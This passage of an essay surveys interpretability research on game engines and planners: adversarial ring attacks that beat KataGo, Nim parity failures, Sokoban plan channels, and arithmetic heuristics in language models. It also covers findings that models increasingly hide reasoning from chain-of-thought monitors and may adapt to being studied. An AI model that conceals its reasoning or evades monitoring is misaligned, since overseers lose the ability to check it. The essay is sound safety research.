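The fleeing stones in a ladder escape only if they run into a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, although people learn them early. Lovering and colleagues cite a similar finding, that an exceptionally strong program could not fully work out a ladder's consequences. Ladders have almost no branches, but reading one out can take about 60 moves, according to xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*, and the result may depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

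Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) investigated how Leela Zero's network reads ladders without search. Du made 50 pairs of boards, one with a ladder breaker and one without, and recorded the log probability the network gave to the attacker's move that continues the ladder. It averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, or probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 per cent. So the network can tell the two kinds of board apart, at least in simple cases.

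To find where it does this, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is a log probability. An effect of 100 per cent means that the copied activations account for the breaker's whole influence on the move.

The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Copying channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent. This lowers the log probability by 0.799 × 2.45 = 1.96, enough to reduce a probability of 39.7 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent. The information also appears about as early as it can. It travels at most two points per layer, so in one of Du's examples it needs at least four layers to get from the breaker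 to the ladder.

But channel 118 doesn't quite match the human concept. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder from the board, the policy changed completely but the channel barely changed. It seems to respond to a stone that could break a ladder, even when there is no ladder. It also covers only one of the four ladder directions. The other three seem to have similar channels, whereas a person learns one idea and applies it in every direction.

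Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders because the network's judgment was much worse for ladders that started shorter or longer. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games because players almost never play them out. We would expect the network to do worse at other lengths if it had a narrow version of the concept.

Search helps, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that programs can still misread ladders after thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem because its developer, David Wu, wrote a separate ladder reader and gave its results to the network as input, but this approach only works for weaknesses the developer already knows about.

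### Rings of stones

A liberty is an empty point directly next to a group of connected stones, and the opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. These rules apply to groups of every shape, so a beginner who can count liberties can see when a ring of stones is about to be captured.

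Wang and colleagues found that KataGo often fails to protect a large ring of its stones from capture. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so they added a hardcoded rule to prevent this and trained another. The second adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

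| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

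People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs.

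Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information from stone to stone without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. Suppose a ring has three liberties. A count that travels around it once gives three, but a second lap gives six and a third gives nine, so a group in danger looks safe. The same method would work on a chain with two ends, the shape of nearly all groups in normal games.

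KataGo's input already includes liberty counts, so a miscount of liberties is probably not the whole explanation. In a comment on Du's post, Wu recommends looking at eyes instead. Extra liberties make a group safer only in some situations, but a group with two or more eyes is almost always safe, so counting one eye twice would lead KataGo to rate a vulnerable group as almost certainly safe.

Some evidence from inside the network is consistent with it having trouble with rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against ring attacks changed the same channels in a similar way. These correlations don't show that the channels cause the misjudgment.

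### Three attempts at a defense

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. He included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against a KataGo network that used search.

After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in one published game the ring was at the side instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent. An attack that suits one version of the network therefore works less well on another, although a person would defend against both forms of the attack in the same way.

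In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on a stronger KataGo network from May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. They also tested two other defenses. The first was nine rounds in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other. The second was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information only from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

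| Defense | Won by a newly trained adversary (65,536 visits per move for the defender) |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. The transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so it is unlikely to discover the attack.

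The defenses made attacks harder. After the arms race, one newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move but only 4 per cent when it had 4,096. KataGo also learned to beat every earlier adversary from the arms race, but it kept failing against new variants, which differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. These differences barely affect how hard the ring is for a person to defend. Tseng and colleagues think training on many more kinds of attack might work, but in their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

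Their newest KataGo network dates from May 2024, so the results don't rule out that later training has fixed the problem.

### A game that depends on parity

Ring-shaped groups are rare, so a Go program arguably loses little by ignoring them. In Nim, however, a single rule decides every position: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in each column. A program can't play well without it. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether AlphaZero-style training would discover this rule.

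The rule for winning Nim depends on parity, or whether a number is odd or even. If there are 100 heaps, each with one object or none, the player to move wins when the number of objects is odd. Someone who sees only 99 of the heaps knows nothing about who is winning, because the last one can reverse the answer. In chess, a player who can't see one corner of the board can still make a reasonable guess, and a network can start from a rough guess like that and refine it. A partial count in Nim doesn't provide even a rough guess to refine.

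Self-play makes this harder because the value output learns from game results, so a later blunder gives earlier positions the wrong label. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), showed that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network guessing parity at random.

Zhou and Riis trained programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5 objects and so on. They checked how often the value output correctly predicted whether the player to move was winning. The last column follows from Nim's rule and shows how often a program would be right if it labelled every position a win for the player to move.

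| Heaps | Possible positions | Value output correct | Always answering "won" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 94% |

The 90 per cent figure for five heaps is therefore weak evidence that the network learned parity. The policy's moves are more informative. With five heaps, it picked winning moves much more often than chance. With seven, it was hardly better than random, even though the program's Elo against its own earlier versions had risen for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

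Two control experiments suggest that the network was the main obstacle. In the first, the researchers kept the training method for five heaps but replaced the network with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. Move accuracy reached about 80 per cent, roughly twice the network's. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take objects only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. But their network was small, and they don't rule out that another AlphaZero-style program could master Nim.

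Riis (2024) proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted type of network can't compute parity for inputs of every size. Such a network has a fixed number of layers, and a small, fixed number of inputs is always enough to switch on any of its units, whereas parity depends on every input. Ordinary networks don't have to meet these restrictions, so the proof alone doesn't explain why the trained programs failed.

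One way around the obstacle is to give the network the previous position as well. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, where every column is even, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. In binary, 101 becomes 011, which changes the fours and twos columns. The player can undo both changes by reducing the 4 to 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 3, without recounting every heap. Riis trained networks on a million examples of such replies with 20 heaps. The network given both positions learned to restore the balance, while the one given only the current position did poorly. But the examples came with correct answers, and the successful network learned only a rule for replying to a move. The rule works only if the previous position was balanced, so it can't judge an arbitrary position.

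### What search repairs

Zhou and Riis also built a chess position that imitates a small Nim game. Leela's policy gave a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. Its value output rated the winning move correctly, so the search switched to it after visiting three positions. Such corrections by search may be why chess and Go engines can do so well without learning parity exactly.

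In Nim, search sometimes found the winning move when the policy favoured losing ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all ten objects from the last heap, but the policy's four most likely moves all lose. After 65,536 simulations, the winning move had 54 per cent of the visits, and after four million it had 99 per cent.

In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The policy assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the winning move had received 0.00021 per cent of the visits, or about nine. The five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, so working backward from the end of the game, as is done to build tablebases, would find the answer almost immediately.

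In the chess puzzles where Leela's network dropped a correct solution, the value output rated the position as winning once the search tried the right move. In this Nim position, the value output was presumably wrong about the result of the right move too, so nothing led the search back to it.

The same problem probably limits search against ring attacks. If KataGo's value output rates a doomed ring as safe, searching more positions mostly adds wrong evaluations until the search reaches the capture itself. That would fit the games, in which KataGo often detected the danger one move too late.

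### Missing or narrow?

Seven-heap Nim is the closest case to an engine missing a concept. The policy rated all moves about equally and the value output was close to zero, even at the starting position, which should be the most familiar. With five heaps, the program played the starting position correctly but failed on some later ones, as expected if it had memorized common positions. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position. A program can become a champion by steering its games toward positions it knows.

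The Go evidence mostly suggests that the engines' concepts are narrow. Leela Zero reads ladders of familiar lengths. KataGo could hardly have become superhuman without judging ordinary groups well, yet it misjudges rings, and after training on some rings it still misjudges others. Tseng and colleagues say that it fails to represent ring shapes at all. That is compatible with KataGo having a narrow concept of groups, because a network with no concept of a ring could still have a method for judging groups that works on every other shape.

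The network's concept of liberties may also differ from the textbook one because a different count is more useful in a fight. In the comment on Du's post, Wu expects a strong network to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. Expert players count this way too. Fighting liberties are harder to compute exactly than textbook liberties, and Wu suspects that networks compute them using many heuristics that almost always work.

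Even a strong network's version of a concept may therefore differ from the human concept of the same name in unfamiliar positions, and a probe may not reveal the difference. If one position in 10,000 contained a dangerous ring, a network could misjudge all of them and still be right about capture 99.99 per cent of the time, and a probe tested on ordinary games would look almost perfect. A better test would compare pairs of positions that differ by a single stone, as Du and Wang's team did, and then repeat the comparison with longer ladders or larger rings than the network's training data is likely to contain.

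## What does the evidence imply for interpreting other AI planners?

Du could test how Leela Zero reads a ladder by adding one stone to the board, because the result is another legal position that is otherwise identical. Such clean comparisons are rare outside games. Changing one fact in a software project or a travel plan usually requires changing others.

Games are also unusually easy to study in other ways. Chess has centuries of named concepts, many of them written as code, but nobody has written comparable code for "this plan depends on a supplier who may not deliver". Stockfish can evaluate a chess move in seconds, and a tablebase gives the exact result. It may take years to find out whether a business plan was good, and nobody can replay those years with a different plan. Leela's search is also a separate program, so researchers can switch it off and study the network alone, whereas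 in a language model the same weights do the planning and everything else.

Because game engines are such favorable test cases, a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on other planners, but its failure would be more worrying.

### A network that plans on a grid

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle similar to a board game. The player moves a figure around a grid to push boxes onto targets. The figure can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Some networks play Sokoban well without being given a search program or a model of the rules. They solve more levels when they get extra time to compute before the first move, which suggests that they plan.

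*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plan inside such a network. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The researchers used linear probes to predict, from those 32 numbers alone, from which direction the figure would next step onto the square, if ever, and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if ever. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

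The network built the routes over several rounds of computation, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replacing a route that turned out to be blocked. This description comes from examples, but the researchers also made the figure stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of the network's later moves improved over these rounds, as one would expect if it was refining a plan.

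To test whether the network uses the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short one. The researchers changed the activations of certain squares by adding a direction taken from the probes:

new activations = old activations + w

On the short route, w was the probe's direction for "never". At the start of the long route, w was the direction for the first step along it. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, for 200 levels of each kind.

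| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's route, probe directions | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Figure's route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The results for boxes are weaker, especially in the first layer, where random directions worked about a third of the time. But in the third layer, the probes' directions worked 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random ones, which leaves little doubt that the network acts on the information the probes detect.

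### How the plan is built

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and found they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers call 59 of these path channels. In a path channel, a high number on a square means that a box or the figure will later leave that square in a particular direction.

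The network's weights show how it builds a route. One set of weights marks the squares next to boxes and targets. Another set copies a marked square's activation to the next square, so the route gets longer with each round. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it. A different route can then grow from the last junction. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the higher activations suppresses the other.

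This process includes heuristics. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn a route only when something blocks it. The network also usually prefers short routes, which its training encouraged by deducting 0.1 points for every step. Yet the researchers found that the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network normally chooses a short route because it connects a box to a target sooner. By exploiting this, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to choose the longer of two routes. Saying that the network prefers short routes therefore describes nearly all its play accurately, even though the network doesn't compare lengths.

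Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a system's goals could differ from those its training rewarded. In this network the difference is harmless, but it would have been hard to discover from ordinary play.

The explanation also helped on unfamiliar levels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, and longer routes tended to fade before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This is stronger evidence than a good probe score, because the researchers used their explanation to choose a change that made the network do something new.

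The account is still incomplete. The researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, so the network depends on those too. The labeled channels also fit their labels imperfectly. A weighted sum of the board's features and the network's later moves had a correlation of about 0.66 with the channels for box routes, or an r² of about 0.44. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, since such a sum leaves out routes that the network considered and rejected.

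The same main mechanisms appeared in four other networks trained separately, which is better evidence of convergence than most chess studies offer. However, all of these networks share a design in which each channel has a place for every square of the grid, so it is natural for them to store a route as marks on a map. A planner that negotiates contracts has no obvious map where a researcher could look for its plan. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

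### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, which are more general than Sokoban networks, and found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the method people learn in school. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 immediately, without writing any steps.

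The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, then replaced the activations of all the other parts with their averages. They measured what the selected parts could do alone by

faithfulness = (selected parts − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the strength of the correct answer in the output, and "nothing" means that every part has its average activation. If the strength were 0.2 with nothing, 1 with the whole model and 0.968 with the selected parts, faithfulness would be 0.768 / 0.8 = 0.96. That was the average they obtained for Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely.

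Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers did most of the computation for each operation. Many respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron supports answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. If a second neuron supported answers ending in 8 and a third supported answers from 140 to 165, only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, would satisfy all three. The model adds up the support from many such neurons and gives the answer with the highest total.

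The researchers could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to a type of heuristic. They then switched off the neurons of each type in turn. Accuracy on problems where that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. Since several types contribute to each answer, the others could often make up for the missing one.

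The model usually had relevant rules for the problems it got wrong. Those problems had slightly more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons gave less support to the correct answer. Some neurons also failed to respond to problems they should have covered. For instance, a neuron for even numbers might respond to most even numbers but not to 226. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones looks similar, since its way of judging groups works on most shapes but not all.

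An AI system can consist almost entirely of describable heuristics and still have no short explanation. A person could state nearly any one of the arithmetic model's rules, and together they account for most of its answers. But the full list covers 3,200 neurons, which is too long for anyone to learn arithmetic from, and the school method is far shorter and always works. The Sokoban network is easier to understand because it reuses a few operations on every square.

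Nikankin and colleagues point out that people defined the types of heuristic, so the classification may reflect what people find easy to recognize. These models also receive a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that receives the digits separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

### Plans in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For 226 − 68, a model might write "226 − 70 = 156, and 156 + 2 = 158". For a longer task, it might list which files it will change and in what order. This text often describes a strategy that a person can read without probes.

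A language model's written reasoning resembles an engine's search because both record intermediate work outside a single pass through the network. But Leela's search determines its move, while a language model's answer need not follow from the reasoning written before it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a person can follow a chain of thought (legibility) from whether it includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer (coverage). A useful chain of thought needs both. "I checked the dates, so the answer is Tuesday" is legible but leaves out the reasoning. The paper treats faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the model's reasoning, as a separate question, because a chain of thought could be clear and sufficient to reach the answer even though the model reached it another way.

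*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this source of information might not last. Models trained more by trial and error and less on human text could drift away from readable reasoning. Training a model's final answers to look good could also change its reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

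OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and some design changes have the same effect. Training on text from other models and later training by trial and error can both help a model control what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

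If so, language models are becoming more like Leela's network without search, which looks several moves ahead but leaves no record of it. Jenner and colleagues needed patching, ablation and probes to find a single later move in chess puzzles. Finding an unwritten plan in a language model would be harder, because researchers might not know what kind of steps to look for.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

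Even a complete written record can be hard to understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

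The claimed proof had no version for people to read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A shortened proof of 76,000 lines was available five days after the release, and it also passed the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's checks. It is more than 220 times shorter than the original and would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines per page.

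The shorter version shows that the original proof was much longer than necessary. But line count measures how much a computer has to process, and a short proof can still be hard for a person to understand. A single Lean command can settle a finite question by trying every case, which gives a very short proof with no explanatory idea in it. Someone can also shorten a proof by removing intermediate results that the checker doesn't need but that might have helped a reader follow the argument. The program that generates a chess tablebase is also short, but it doesn't explain why any position is won.

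Explaining the proof is a separate task. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the original into 14 components and summarizes it in three sentences, as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. As of 22 November, it reduced the hard estimate to 13 simpler statements but proved none of them outright. Mathematicians could describe the overall strategy within days, but the proof of the hard estimate existed only in Lean.

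A good test of an explanation would be whether mathematicians can use its main idea to prove something else or predict where the method will fail. A shorter proof may help them do this because there is less to study.

The proof is correct regardless of how Claude found it, so mathematicians can rely on it without understanding the model. A plan for running a power grid doesn't come with a proof that it is correct. If nobody can check the plan independently, people have to rely more on understanding how the system chose it.

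### Does success in games carry over?

The best argument for optimism is that the networks, without being taught, learned much that people recognize. AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts from self-play, and the Sokoban network developed a planning method that researchers could describe in a few sentences. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts roughly this. Researchers also used their findings to change the networks' behavior, sometimes for the better, as when Sandmann and colleagues recovered solutions that Leela's network had found and then overridden.

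However, some of this success comes from researchers choosing subjects they can define, such as pinned pawns and box routes. The strongest results about planning also come from small networks or from tactical puzzles with a single solution. Without search, Leela's network plays within the human range, so these results are weak evidence about the part of Olah's curve beyond human strength.

The Go results are the more serious reason for doubt. KataGo was superhuman, and thousands of strong amateurs and professionals had studied its play, yet researchers found its weakness with rings of stones only by training a program to attack it. In most other fields, people have less experience to draw on and no easy way to run the equivalent of a million test games.

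Another problem is that methods that work on game engines might fail on language models that adapt to those methods. KataGo's training doesn't reward it for misleading a probe, and it has no information about being studied. But a language model can read about monitoring, and OpenAI's results suggest that models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

The evidence from games therefore gives reason for optimism about finding some of the concepts a planner uses and testing whether they affect its choices. It gives much less reason to expect an explanation complete enough to rule out a dangerous exception.

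### Testing another planner

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent that manages its files treats irreversible steps with care. Researchers train a probe for "this step can't be undone", and it correctly predicts whether the agent will ask for permission in 98 per cent of 10,000 tasks. The other 200 tasks might be harmless noise, or they might include every case in which the files belonged to another company. The overall percentage would be the same either way, so somebody has to read those 200 tasks. McGrath and colleagues learned from their probe's worst errors in this way.

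Published figures for what researchers can describe are also hard to compare, because they measure different things:

| Network | What the description covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's network | At most about 75% of the variance in scores, using the old named concepts | At least 25% of the variance |
| Sokoban network | 75 of 96 channels | 21 channels without a label |
| Llama3-8B on arithmetic | 91% of the most important neurons | 9% with no clear pattern |

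A labeled channel or neuron may also do things its label doesn't describe, so the last two rows probably overstate how much of the behavior people understand.

The next step would be to change the agent's activations along the probe's direction and see whether the agent asks for permission more or less often. The Sokoban work shows why it isn't enough for a probe to predict well. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network choose a different move by changing its plan for the figure. They succeeded 21 per cent of the time using directions from earlier probes, and 53 per cent when they changed the path channels directly. The probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. The experiment would need random directions and unrelated concepts as controls, since in Sokoban even random changes often sent the figure the long way round.

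The researchers should then repeat both tests on tasks unlike those they used to train the probe. For the file agent, these might involve an unfamiliar storage system, or a step that can be undone for only an hour. They could also train a second AI to search for tasks in which the agent destroys something but the probe detects no danger. In Go, this kind of search kept producing new variants of attacks after KataGo had learned to stop the old ones, so one round of testing would not be enough.

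All of this assumes that "can't be undone" is the right concept. The agent might instead respond to something narrower, such as the word "delete", or to a distinction that people don't usually make. To find out, researchers could collect pairs of similar tasks where the agent asks for permission in only one, and look for what separates the two in its activations. Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts with a similar method. If people who study a few of these pairs can then predict what the agent will do in new ones, they have learned something about it that no one had thought of beforehand.
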